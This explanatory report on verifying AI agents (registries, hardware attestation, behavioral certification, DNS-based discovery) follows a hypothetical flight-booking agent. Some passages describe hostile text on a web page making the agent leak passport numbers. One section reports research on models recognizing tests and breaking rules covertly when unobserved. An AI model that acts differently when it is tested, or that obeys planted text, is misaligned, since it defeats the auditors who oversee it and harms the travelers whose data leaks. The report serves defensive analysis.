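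Drake has proposed a registry that would make this check itself. The design copies the structure of the domain name system, with a governing body, registry operators and registrars. The registrars verify hardware attestation and issue tokens that other services can check with existing login software. Of the registry proposals here, this one comes closest to proving what an agent runs, because it doesn't rely on the operator's own declaration as the starting evidence. A service that accepts the token still has to trust that the registrar checked properly and recently enough.

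### Where the measurement stops

Suppose the travel firm uses protected hardware, supplies fresh reports and runs a program whose hash is on the approved list. The customer then knows which program answered, but not whether it is any good, because even a badly written program has a hash. If the firm publishes its code, outsiders can read it, build it and compare the result with the reported hash. If the code is private, she depends on an auditor who has seen it.

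The model is a larger gap, because a hash of the firm's program doesn't cover weights on another company's servers. *Who Governs the Machine?* describes attestation of a whole virtual machine, including the model's weights, which works only if the weights are on that machine. The model's host could attest its own servers, and the booking agent could check the host's report before sending anything. The host could keep its weights secret, since a hash doesn't reveal them, but it would have to tell verifiers which configurations to expect. If even some of the configuration codes that Ristea and Mavroudis collected from OpenAI reflect real differences in software, the list of configurations would be long and would need constant updating.

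The table applies both approaches to the five changes in the booking agent. The last column assumes that the model runs on the attested hardware.

| Change | ANS v2 registration | Attestation of the firm's program | Attestation of program and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights behind the model's name | Only if the firm learns of it and registers a version | No | Yes |
| Edited instructions | Only if the firm registers a version | Yes, if the hash covers the instructions | Yes, if the hash covers the instructions |
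| Altered outside tool | Only if the firm learns of it and registers a version | No | No |
| Accumulated memory | No | No | No |
| Hostile text on a page | No | No | No |

Better hardware would not change the last two rows. If the hotel's web page causes the agent to send out a passport number, the processor can still correctly report that the agent's software is unaltered. Researchers noticed a version of this problem long before language models. Kil and colleagues argued that attestation should cover how a program behaves while running as well as its state when the machine starts, according to *Attestation is All You Need* (2026). That paper's own system, AEGIS, is for agents on shared high-performance computers, and it attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from the authorized job. A similar system might catch the booking agent sending a passport number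 to an unknown address, but someone would first have to specify what a permitted booking looks like, which requires a judgment about conduct that a hash cannot supply.

Frequent releases cause a more ordinary problem. Courtney and colleagues set a threshold of 1,000 registrations an hour for an RA. A million agents each releasing one new version a week would produce about 6,000 an hour. Registration is automatic, so several RAs could share that work, but inspection is much slower. If an auditor needs two weeks to review an agent that changes weekly, the version she approves is already two releases old. The purchasing agent must then either refuse the current version or accept one that nobody has inspected. A company that needs its flights booked will probably accept it, perhaps on the condition that it comes from the same publisher as the last version.

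### The precedent of code signing

Most software that people install is already protected by code signing. A publisher signs a program with a private key, and a certificate authority issues a certificate that links the key to the publisher's name. The operating system checks the signature before it installs or runs the program, and it can warn the user or block the program if anyone has altered the file.

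This is a closer precedent for an agent index than website certificates are, because the signature covers the software itself and not just the name of the server that delivers it. ANS falls between the two because its identity certificate names a version, as a software release does, but the certificate's signature does not cover a program file.

With code signing, the user's computer holds the file it is about to run and can calculate the hash itself. The customer of a hosted agent sees only the agent's answers, so she needs remote attestation to get equivalent information, and this requires extra trust in hardware.

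Signatures have worked well against people who alter a file after the publisher signs it. They did not stop Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that installed drivers signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. They also did not stop an attack, uncovered in 2020, on SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. The attackers broke into the system that builds the company's software and added a back door to updates before the company signed them. Thousands of customers installed these validly signed updates.

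A travel firm in SolarWinds' position would register the new version, publish an SBOM in good faith and produce genuine hardware reports. The back door would be in the official release, so the hash would still match. A signed record of a program's source code and build process makes this kind of tampering easier to find. Courtney and colleagues recommend such records for ANS's own software kit, which handles agents' private keys, but don't require them for the agents that register.

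Version records were more useful once the SolarWinds attack was known. SolarWinds could say which releases contained the back door, and customers could check whether they had installed one. An ANS log would let an agent's customers make a similar check if the operator had declared every release and the customers had recorded which version handled each request.

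## Can anyone certify how an agent will behave?

Even with a perfect code-integrity attestation, the engineering company would not know how the booking agent will behave. A behavioral attestation is a signed statement about an agent's conduct, based on tests, an audit or the agent's record. Anyone can sign one, but it is much harder to gather enough evidence to support it.

### Why a domain is easier to test

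A CA can test whether an applicant controls agent.example.com in seconds, at almost no cost, and get a yes-or-no answer. Another CA that repeats the test will nearly always get the same result. The test also directly checks what is being certified, because controlling a domain mostly means being able to publish there.

Suppose an examiner asks the booking agent for the cheapest flight from Boston to Denver on a Tuesday. The agent finds one that is $90 cheaper than the rest but has a 35-minute connection in Chicago. One examiner might pass the agent for doing what it was told, and another might fail it because the traveler could easily miss the second flight. Examiners would also have to agree on a pass mark, and a 1% error rate may be tolerable for restaurant reservations but far too high for prescriptions. The agent may do well on domestic flights and badly on trips that need a visa. And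 because a language model's output is usually partly random, the agent may handle the same request differently tomorrow.

Some designers of naming systems leave it to auditors and reputation services to judge how agents behave. In the ANS draft, Courtney and colleagues say that the Registration Authority establishes who an agent is and does not evaluate whether it is well governed or well behaved. Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, calls his proposed registry "a continuity service, not a behavior authority".

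### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Suppose an auditor defines failure so clearly that everyone agrees on it, runs the booking agent through n independent tests, and sees no failures. Let p be the agent's true failure rate, meaning the share of all such tasks that it would get wrong. The agent passes one test with probability 1 − p, and it passes all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

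(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. An agent that takes 100,000 actions a day could therefore pass every test and still fail up to 100 times a day on average, though its true failure rate may be much lower or even zero. A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 158 failures a day.

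Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 300,000 tests with no failures. If a person needs five minutes to judge each booking, 3,000 tests take 250 hours and 300,000 take 25,000 hours, or about twelve years of one examiner's work. A program can grade some results, such as whether the fare was within the budget, but someone has to check that program too.

Small failure rates also add up within a task. If a booking takes 20 actions, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of failing, about 2% of bookings will contain a failure.

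The bound holds only if the tests are independent. An auditor who makes 3,000 tests by changing the dates in 30 sample bookings may have little more evidence than 30 tests would give, and the bound for 30 tests is about 10%. The bound also applies only to the version the auditor tested. After the travel firm edits the agent's instructions in May, the earlier results are still a reason to expect decent work, but they no longer bound the failure rate.

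Finally, the bound holds only on average, over tasks like those in the tests. If the auditor drew the test tasks at random from last year's bookings, the bound applies to bookings of that kind. It does not cover a hotel page with hidden instructions if the tests included no such page. Attackers also don't choose tasks at random. Someone who finds a sentence that makes the agent give up a passport number can put that sentence on a thousand pages, and the agent may fail on every one.

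### When the model recognizes the test

The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently during official emissions tests because their engine software detected the test conditions and reduced pollution while the test lasted. On the road, American regulators said in 2015, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

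Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. Its training data includes many descriptions of tests, and test requests often look artificial. For example, a test might involve a traveler named John Doe, an airline that doesn't exist, and an easily accessible file of passwords.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues tested how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human comparison group. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary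 chats, which is a problem for anyone certifying agents.

There is some evidence that models recognize tests unprompted and behave differently when they do, though neither follows from being able to recognize a test when asked. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from its automated behavior tests. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and the rate at which it did so in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned being tested more often, and further experiments showed that it broke fewer rules when its reasoning included such remarks. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the tests.

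Those figures are for models from 2025, and this ability seems to be growing. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

An auditor can make her tests harder to recognize by booking real routes through ordinary customer accounts. She would have to pay for some tickets, but she would see what customers see. This works less well for testing dangerous behavior, because she can't risk real travelers' passport numbers to find out whether the agent would send them to a criminal. For the worst failures, she has to rely on artificial tests, which the model is more likely to recognize.

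### Audit claims in AgentFacts

Under NANDA, other parties would audit and sign the claims that agents make about themselves. Raskar and colleagues propose grouping these issuers into "trust zones", such as an industry or a region, each with its own rules. Zones could accept one another's issuers by cross-signing. A client could accept only issuers on its own list, or require at least two independent audits of each agent.

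Credentials signed by auditors would improve on the self-written Agent Card if the auditors did good work. Raskar and colleagues go further and say that signed credentials ensure agents can't spoof their skills. A signature prevents other people from forging or altering the auditor's claim, but the auditor can still sign a claim that is false or too vague to be true or false.

The sample record for a Salesforce translation agent makes several vague claims. It gives a performance score of 4.8 without a scale or the name of a test. The auditor is "Capabilities Auditor v2.1", which sounds more like a program than an organization. The record lists an error rate of 0.003 but doesn't define an error. At 100,000 translations a day, that rate would mean 300 errors a day, which could be missing commas or reversed medical instructions. The agent is described as supporting more than 25 languages, but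 its list of supported languages has six.

The values are illustrative and aren't evidence about Salesforce's real products. The record also has an address for audit evidence, where a client might find the missing details. But a client could verify every signature on a real record filled in this way and still be unsure what the auditor had tested.

A recent signature also doesn't show that the agent was recently audited. Raskar and colleagues suggest credentials that last less than five minutes, so that issuers can withdraw trust quickly. But an issuer could re-sign the same claim every few minutes for a year without testing the agent again.

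### Scores from a Trust Index

ANS has a separate role, called a Trust Index provider, for judging how agents behave. The provider collects registration records from ANS's transparency logs, adds evidence from elsewhere, and gives each agent a numeric score in a signed credential. Several providers could compete.

Courtney and colleagues divide the evidence into three layers. Registration records cover identity. The second layer, which they call operational maturity, is covered by auditors' documents, such as SOC 2 reports on a company's security controls, which change every few months or once a year. The third is behavioral evidence, such as settlement rates and dispute flags, which can change within seconds. In GoDaddy's account of the system, Courtney adds response times and malware reports, which independent monitoring services would collect.

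An operator can raise some of these scores without improving the agent's conduct. Under the ANS draft, a certificate that includes the organization's name raises the identity score, and publishing a metadata file raises the integrity score. It's reasonable to reward both steps because they make the agent easier to check, and a client that reads each score separately won't be misled. But a client that compares only overall scores might choose an agent that is better documented but behaves worse.

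The behavioral evidence can also miss serious harm. Suppose the booking agent completes every booking but secretly copies passport numbers to an outsider, as postmark-mcp did with emails. The payments settle, and no customer complains because none of them knows about the copying. Courtney's example, an attack that makes an agent's success rate plummet, is easier to detect.

Updates create another difficulty. Under the draft, a provider can attach an agent's reputation to its domain name, so the record carries over from version 1.0.0 to 1.1.0, and the new version gets credit for bookings the old one made. Resetting the record with each version would prevent this, but an agent with weekly releases would never have more than a week's record.

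MolTrust, a Zurich company that sells a rival system, criticizes the Trust Index in *June 2026. Big names. Big announcement. All that AI* (2026). The critique quotes the Trust Index specification, which lets clients verify a provider's signature "without crawling logs or recomputing scores". Scores run from 0 to 100, but the specification does not standardize how providers calculate them, so two providers can give the same agent different scores. The specification compares this to two credit bureaus assessing the same borrower.

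MolTrust objects that a borrower can dispute a credit score, whereas an agent in a transaction that lasts milliseconds can't. This is only partly right, because the agent's operator is usually a company that can complain on its behalf. A more serious problem is that a client who sees scores of 62 and 85 from different providers can't tell which one better predicts a failed booking. Providers could help by publishing how often agents in each score range later failed. Clients could then compare providers by checking past scores against outcomes, as people do with weather forecasts.

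MolTrust's alternative is to publish both the formula and the data, so that anyone can recompute a score. Its example is a solvency score based on deposits recorded on a blockchain. MolTrust acknowledges that most agents currently score zero because their balances come from credit grants rather than deposits. Even a high score would show only that an agent had money. The method works because blockchain deposits are already public and easy to count, unlike the quality of an itinerary.

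DataDome's *Agent Trust Score* makes a narrower prediction, estimating how likely an agent is to send legitimate traffic to a particular customer's site. Because DataDome computes the score separately for each customer, an agent that buys tickets honestly from one site and scrapes prices from another can get a different score at each. The score still combines evidence of fraud with how securely an agent can be identified and how well known it is, so an honest newcomer may start at a disadvantage. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) proposes sending a score for runtime behavior together with the agent's identity.

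### Reputation and cheap names

Clients could pool their own experience instead of relying on a scoring company. ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard published in August 2025, has a registry for this purpose. After using the booking agent, a customer can post a rating that anyone can read and the travel firm can't delete. The standard also has a registry for validators' results. A validator might, for example, rerun an agent's work and lose a deposit if its report turns out to be wrong.

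ERC-8004 forbids an agent's owner from rating the agent, but the owner can create any number of Ethereum addresses for free and post ratings from those. The standard warns of this problem, and its function for summarizing ratings requires the reader to specify which reviewers to count. A company with trusted business partners can do that easily, but a newcomer would first have to find out which reviewers are honest.

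Cheap names also let an agent's operator escape a bad record. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analyzed this in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, people repeatedly meet at random, and each can cooperate or cheat. Everyone can see the history attached to a name, but anyone can take a new name for free, so a cheat with a new name looks the same as an honest newcomer. If people trust newcomers, others can gain by cheating, changing names and cheating again.

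People can discourage cheating and then starting again under a new name by treating newcomers badly enough that cheaters lose more by starting again than they gain by cheating. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues", and they show that no other arrangement in their model does substantially better as long as names are free. Honest newcomers have to pay the dues too, which is the social cost in the paper's title.

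The dues also have to be substantial. The harmless early versions of postmark-mcp were dues of a kind, but they took the publisher almost no effort or money. An agent index could impose a longer wait, a deposit or a limit on the size of early transactions, but each would also burden a small firm with a good new agent.

Friedman and Resnick consider making new names harder to get, either by charging for them or by giving each person a single name that can't be replaced. Drake's proposal uses hardware for an approach between the two. At its two strongest tiers, each identity needs its own security chip or physical token, with evidence from the manufacturer that the device is genuine. The registry keeps a permanent record of each device and never accepts it for a second identity. Drake wants only one such registry in the world, because a rival could let the same device obtain another identity.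 The hardware evidence covers the device and its keys but doesn't establish which program the agent runs.

Requiring a hardware token for each identity works like an entry fee, because anyone can buy another token. If a suitable token costs $50, someone who wants a thousand identities for posting fake reviews has to spend $50,000. That would deter a lot of spam, but not a fraudster who expects to steal $500 under each name. Nothing physical stops a token's owner from selling it along with its good record, either.

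Many agents would also fall outside the strongest tiers. An agent whose key is held in a cloud provider's virtual hardware would be in the "virtual" tier, where Drake does not claim that physical scarcity limits how many identities the provider can create. Software-only agents can join at the "declared" tier, where new identities need no hardware. Drake stresses that a tier describes the strength of the evidence for an agent's identity, not how the agent behaves, so a fraudster with a genuine token would qualify for a top tier.

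ANS offers an easier way to link an operator's names. A registration can include a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code for a company, and a Trust Index provider can then combine the records of all agents registered under that code. Because the code is optional, a company with a bad record can leave it out. To deter this, a provider would have to give agents without a code lower scores, which would again penalize honest newcomers.

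### Who pays the certifier?

The comparison with credit bureaus leaves out who pays. Lenders pay for most credit reports, and they lose money if a report is wrong. For an agent's audit, the payer is more likely to be the operator, who wants the agent to pass. An auditor who fails too many agents may lose customers to a more lenient one.

Companies have already tried to certify websites' conduct as well as their names. TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites could display if they met its standards. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, first circulated in 2006, Benjamin Edelman tested whether sites with the seal were safer. He took about half a million of the most visited websites, as measured by a large internet provider, and compared those TRUSTe had certified with the rest. His safety data came from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised. Its software visited sites, downloaded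 their programs to check for spyware, and signed up with new email addresses to see how much spam arrived.

SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of TRUSTe-certified sites as untrustworthy, more than twice the 2.5% rate among other sites. The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, so simple personal pages, which rarely cause trouble and rarely buy seals, don't fully explain it.

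Edelman explains the result by adverse selection. A famous airline gains little from a seal because people already trust it, while an unknown company that bundles spyware with its screensavers gains a lot. A careful certifier would reject the second company, but if the check is easy to pass, that company has more reason than the airline to buy a seal. Edelman found no such pattern for BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements. Its certified sites were slightly safer than average.

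The comparison is imperfect because TRUSTe certified sites' privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor looked for spam and spyware, so a site could deserve the seal and still fail Edelman's test. But few visitors who saw a badge with "trust" in its name would have known the difference. An agent index that displays "verified" beside an agent's name would invite the same mistake. TRUSTe's checks were also weaker than it claimed. In 2014 it settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped its promised annual review in more than 1,000 cases.

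*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a field experiment on auditors' incentives in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

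The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment alone mattered. Repeating the measurements may have mattered just as much, and that is harder with agents because a second auditor needs the same version of the agent and an agreed definition of failure. But an agent marketplace could copy the whole arrangement by charging every operator a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

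### Certification schemes for agents

Some companies already certify agents. AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company introduced in 2025, covers areas including security, safety and reliability. A certificate lasts a year, with new technical tests at least every quarter. The company also arranges insurance for agents. An insurer that accepts a bad certificate may have to pay for the resulting harm, so it has a reason to want strict tests. But that incentive is limited to the losses its policies cover, and a traveler whose passport number leaks may never make a claim.

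Even quarterly testing, which is frequent for an audit, would be too slow for the booking agent, whose model, instructions and seat-selection tool all changed between March and July. Whether such a certificate remains useful depends on which changes the operator must report and which require new tests.

In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the Appia Foundation, which plans to publish testing criteria and evaluation guidelines for AI models, systems and applications. Its first members include the insurance specialist Armilla AI, the testing company Nemko, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, whose own products the criteria could cover. The announcement describes the specifications' purpose but gives no test results.

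Appia's central idea is that evidence should pass down the supply chain. If the model's developer shows that the model meets certain requirements, the travel firm could reuse that evidence and test only its own part. This would avoid much repeated work, and it suits properties that stay with a component, such as how the developer documented its training data. It suits behavior less well, because a model that is safe in a chat window may cause harm once the travel firm gives it a payment card and a memory. Someone therefore has to test the combination.

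The most useful evidence for any of these schemes would be an Edelman-style comparison of certified and uncertified agents doing similar work. It would have to count failures that the certifier did not select. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the number of companies in a scheme is evidence only of its popularity.

### A narrower certificate

An auditor can avoid many of these problems by claiming less. She could certify that one version of the booking agent did one kind of task well on a particular set of tests, and have the certificate expire soon. The table compares such a certificate, whose figures are invented, to the sample record in AgentFacts.

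| Item | Sample AgentFacts record | Narrow certificate for the booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 1.2.1 | 1.0.0, with hashes of its instructions and tool list and the model's version name |
| Task | Translation and summaries | Economy flights within the United States, under a stated budget |
| Definition of failure | None | Wrong date or airport, fare over budget, or passport data sent to anyone except the airline |
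| Tests | Address for audit evidence | 3,000 requests drawn at random from last year's bookings, and 500 with hostile text on a page |
| Result | Score of 4.8; error rate of 0.003 | No failures in the 3,000; four in the 500 |
| Examiner | "Capabilities Auditor v2.1"; certified by Salesforce | A named laboratory, with a statement of who paid it |
| Expiry | One year after certification | After 30 days or at the next version |

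A client can use these results. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is at most about 0.1% on ordinary bookings, based on 3,000 tests with no failures, and at most about 1.8% on hostile pages of the tested kinds, based on four failures in 500 tests. The engineering company's purchasing agent could check automatically that the certificate covers a trip from Boston to Denver but not one to Nairobi, then ask an employee to approve the Nairobi booking.

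The auditor would have to decide how much of her test set to publish. If she publishes all of it, the travel firm can tune the agent to those 3,000 requests, but if she keeps it secret, nobody else can judge whether the tests were any good. She could publish a hash of the test set with the certificate and release the tests when the certificate expires. Outsiders could then confirm that she had not swapped the tests, and she would write new ones for the next certificate.

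An expiry date also won't reveal a change that happens on the second day. The cheap hourly test for changes in hosted models could prompt the auditor to recheck the agent before the 30 days are up, but it would miss changes in the agent's memory and in outside tools.

Cost would limit these certificates more than technology would. Judging 3,000 test bookings at five minutes each and $50 an hour costs $12,500, which the firm would have to pay every month for one task. That may be reasonable for an agent that spends millions of dollars on other people's behalf, but not for one that reserves restaurant tables. For cheaper agents, customers may get more protection from a spending limit, a right to a refund and a person who approves unusual purchases, because these reduce the damage from failures no auditor predicted.

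## Is the domain name system too slow or too small for agents?

Before a client can check an agent's hash or read an auditor's certificate, it has to find the agent's current address. Project NANDA argued in 2025 that the domain name system (DNS) would fail at this step because there will be too many agents and they will change too quickly.

In *Upgrade or Switch*, Raskar and colleagues support this with three numbers. The first, from a vendor's help page, is that a DNS change takes 24 to 48 hours to reach everyone in the worst case. The second is a guess that the internet may soon have trillions of agents, compared with about five billion human users. The third is a design target that an index should pass on updates worldwide in less than a second.

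### Where the 48 hours come from

Resolvers keep an old DNS answer until its time to live (TTL) runs out, which causes the delay people call "propagation". If the travel firm's record normally has a TTL of one hour, the firm can cut it to 60 seconds the day before it moves its booking agent. Nearly all its customers will then reach the new host within a minute of the move.

Raskar and colleagues accept that large providers pick up changes within seconds. Their worst case is a delay of 24 to 48 hours at consumer internet providers whose resolvers ignore short TTLs and keep answers longer. They cite a page titled "Why doesn't my domain work?" for that figure, from DNS Made Easy, a company that sells DNS hosting. They don't estimate how many resolvers behave this way or how many agents would depend on them.

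Two days can also be the correct delay when a firm moves its DNS to another company. The .com registry's records, which list each domain's name servers, have long had a TTL of 48 hours, so the firm may have to keep its old name servers running for that long. Moving only its agent doesn't change those records.

Shorter TTLs mean more queries. For a busy name, a resolver queries again about 24 times a day if the TTL is an hour, 1,440 times if it is a minute and 86,400 times if it is a second. DNS counts TTLs in whole seconds, so the only value below one is zero, which means resolvers should not reuse the answer. Ordinary DNS can deliver most changes within a minute with a reasonable number of queries, but updates in under a second would require the server to notify clients.

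An existing standard, DNS Push, lets a client keep a connection open so the server can send it changes as they happen. Raskar and colleagues give DNS Push a target of under one second worldwide in their comparison of upgrading the web's systems with replacing them. They expect an upgrade, including wider use of the newer IPv6 addresses, to take 12 to 18 months, and a replacement to take three to five years. If these estimates are right, DNS could meet the project's speed target sooner than a new system could.

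### Who needs an update in under a second?

Raskar and colleagues ask whether agents will need to find and authenticate each other in 5, 50 or 500 milliseconds, and acknowledge that the thresholds "have yet to be measured". Their case for speed depends on agents that change hosts every few seconds or create helper agents for brief tasks.

Neither example clearly needs a fast public index. A firm that runs an agent on many machines can put them behind a load balancer, a server with a fixed address that passes each request to a working machine. The address clients use then stays the same when the agent moves. A helper agent that exists for ten seconds rarely needs a public name, because the agent that created it has its address and can give it to anyone who needs it. Operators have good reason to keep a stable address for agents that strangers look up, such as the booking agent.

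NANDA's own design also relies on stored answers. The sample index record in *Beyond DNS* has a TTL of one hour, so a client could use an outdated record for up to an hour, as with the travel firm's DNS record. Raskar and colleagues suggest TTLs of one to six hours for an agent's fixed addresses, 5 to 15 minutes for addresses that rotate, and 30 to 60 seconds for answers from a routing service. The design can still react quickly to a failure if the client asks the routing service at every connection, but that speed comes from the routing service, which a client could also reach through a DNS name.

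The index needs fewer updates if it holds a stable pointer to a document that changes. *Beyond DNS* describes a load of 10 billion updates an hour, or about 2.8 million a second. At the paper's goal of 10,000 updates a second for each shard, or section of the index, that would take 278 shards. If moving the changeable data elsewhere cuts updates 10,000-fold, as Raskar and colleagues expect, one shard could handle the remaining 280 or so a second. DNS can reduce updates in the same way. The travel firm can leave the record for agent.example.com alone for a year and edit the Agent Card on its web server every hour.

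Only two parts of the speed objection hold up. Some resolvers ignore short TTLs, and ordinary DNS can't notify a client of a change. The resulting delay matters most when a client has to stop trusting an agent, which is a harder problem than finding the agent's new address.

### Would a trillion agents need a trillion domains?

The number of times a program runs is a poor guide to how many entries an agent index would need. A booking agent that serves a million customers needs only one name, as does a serverless function (a small program that a cloud provider starts on request) that runs a million times. Raskar and colleagues count runs when they cite the trillions of serverless functions that cloud providers run each month, along with the three-to-one ratio of connected devices to people, as evidence that trillions of agents are coming.

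Even a trillion agents would not need a trillion registered domains. *Beyond DNS* puts the number of addresses in DNS today at 300 million, which works out to about 3,300 agents per address. A company could name its agents as subdomains, such as agent1.example.com, and one wildcard record can cover them all if they share a server. It could also use paths, such as example.com/agent1, which need no DNS records of their own because the web server handles everything after the slash.

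Agents don't each need their own network address. Thousands of small websites already share one, and the server uses the name in each request to tell them apart. Raskar and colleagues calculate a cost of about $400 billion a month for a different design, which leases a separate IPv4 address, the older and scarcer kind, for each of a trillion agents.

The paper's objection to subdomains and paths is better. A platform that hosts an agent under its own domain controls the agent's name and can see and slow its traffic. The agent's operator also loses the name when the agent moves to another platform. A firm with its own domain avoids most of this, because it can point agent.example.com at a new host and keep the name. The problem remains for people who don't have a domain or can't manage one.

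### How much fits in one answer

DNS could also be too small if an agent's description doesn't fit in an answer. A DNS answer usually travels as a single packet. Since 2020, operators have aimed to keep answers below 1,232 bytes, because networks may split larger packets and lose some of the pieces.

*Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents* (Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether an agent's basic description would fit in the domain name system (DNS). All four authors work at Verisign, which runs the .com registry. They have a stake in the answer because another paper by Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues, *DNS-Based Agent Naming (DAN)* (2026), proposes two new DNS record types for agents.

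Because data on working agents was scarce, the researchers used substitutes. They took 119,757 different web addresses from a catalog of public APIs, and 90% were at most 108 bytes long. They then searched the source code of 62,739 MCP server entries for tool names, without running the servers, and found at least one tool in 13,607 of them (21.7%). Of those servers, 90% had at most 19 tools, and 90% of the tool names had at most 26 characters. The researchers multiplied 19 by 26 to get an allowance of 494 bytes for tool names.

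| Part of the answer | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Web address of the agent | 108 |
| Names of its tools | 494 |
| Name of its protocol | 7 |
| Digital signature on the DNS data | 296 |
| Fingerprint of the agent's certificate | 35 |
| Packet header, names and other DNS fields | 86 |
| Total | 1,026 |

The total is 83% of the 1,232-byte target. This estimate assumes an older type of signature, and the newer type that many domains now use would reduce the total to about 834 bytes.

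Seethiraju and colleagues call the 494 bytes a conservative upper bound. It is generous for most servers, since 90% of those with detectable tools needed at most 323 characters for all their tool names together. But 5% needed more than 572 characters, and 1% needed more than 1,918, too many to fit even without the rest of the answer. If the other parts stay the same, the answer has room for 700 characters of tool names, enough for between 95% and 99% of these servers. For a larger answer, a client can repeat the query over TCP, which takes extra round trips and occasionally fails.

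The study answers the size question reasonably well for short descriptions. A tool name such as search_flights suggests what an agent does but not which airlines it covers or what it charges. The researchers had tool names for only 22% of entries, and the other 78% may differ. They sent no DNS queries, so the study provides no evidence about how quickly an agent could find another or how soon it would see a change. They propose measuring the number and speed of lookups in later work, and comparing DNS with systems such as NANDA.

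### A DNS-AID lookup, record by record

DNS for AI Discovery (DNS-AID) uses existing DNS record types to describe agents. Mozley, Williams and colleagues (2026) set it out in the Internet-Draft *DNS for AI Discovery*. An Internet-Draft is a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF. Engineers at Deutsche Telekom, Amazon and Infoblox, which sells DNS services, are among the draft's authors. The Agent Name Service uses the DNS-AID format for its main DNS records, according to It's FOSS.

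Suppose the engineering company's purchasing agent knows the name agent.example.com. It first asks for the name's service binding (SVCB) record, which might look like this:

```
agent.example.com. 3600 IN SVCB 1 host.provider.example (
    alpn="a2a" port=443 ipv4hint=192.0.2.1
    well-known=agent-card.json
    cap=<address of description> cap-sha256=<hash> )
```

The number 3600 is the TTL in seconds. The name after "SVCB 1" belongs to the server that runs the agent, here at a hosting company. The second line gives the agent's protocol (A2A) and the port and network address to connect to. The record also gives the locations of the Agent Card and a description of the agent's capabilities, along with a hash of that description.

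The purchasing agent also asks for a TLSA record at _443._tcp.agent.example.com, which holds a fingerprint of the certificate or key that the server should present. It can send this query at the same time as the first, so the second record need not add a full round trip.

The purchasing agent then connects to the server and compares the certificate with the fingerprint. If the firm has published no TLSA record, the agent is usually set to check the certificate as a browser would. Finally, it downloads the capability description, computes its hash and compares that with the hash in the SVCB record. If the two differ, it has to reject the description.

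The draft recommends signing these records with DNSSEC, the security extension for DNS, and requires it for TLSA records. The signatures let the purchasing agent confirm that whoever controls example.com's DNS published the records. Mozley and colleagues warn that genuine records can still point to a malicious agent.

If the purchasing agent knows only the company, it looks up the SVCB record at _index._agents.example.com. The record points to a server with a list of the company's agents. The purchasing agent chooses one, stores its name and looks it up the same way. The draft leaves the format of the list to other standards.

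DNS-AID partly addresses NANDA's objection about platforms, because the travel firm can run its agent on another company's server under its own domain name. But updates are no faster than in ordinary DNS, and the draft's sample agent records also have a TTL of one hour.

### How NANDA's position moved

In 2025, Raskar and colleagues wrote that an open internet of agents "cannot be realized within the constraints of DNS". By 2026, the NANDA project proposed working alongside DNS. *A Global Switchboard for the Agentic Web* describes how a client would give NANDA's index an agent's identity and learn which discovery system to use, such as DNS-AID or a company's own registry. *Federated Resolution for AI Agent Discovery Using AI Catalog and NandaIndex*, an Internet-Draft that Raskar, Sharaf and Chari submitted on July 19, 2026, still aimed to connect these separate systems.

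The next day, Raskar, Sharaf and Chari (2026) replaced it with *Registry-Assisted Discovery for AI Agents and Workloads Without DNS Discovery Anchors*, which drops the switchboard. A client that knows a company's DNS-AID record or published catalog now goes there instead of to NANDA's index. The index serves publishers who can't readily use DNS in this way, and it may not refer clients to other directories. The case for the index rests on these publishers, and the new draft does not repeat the 2025 claims about trillions of agents or updates in under a second.

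Moon Bakery, one of its examples, owns moon-bakery.example, but a web-hosting company manages its site, and nobody at the bakery knows how to publish DNS records for an agent. A second company hosts the Agent Card for the bakery's ordering agent, and a cloud provider runs the agent. To join the index, the bakery puts a proof file on its website, and a registry checks the file much as a certificate authority would. A customer's agent can then ask the registry for orders@moon-bakery.example. The registry returns the address of the Agent Card and evidence that the bakery approved it.

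The example is less convincing than it looks because a bakery that can put a proof file on its website could instead put a short catalog there with a link to its Agent Card. Customers' agents could then find the card without a registry or any new DNS records. The registry would be more useful if it were easier for the bakery to use, or if it accepted another proof the draft allows, such as a statement from the bakery's registrar.

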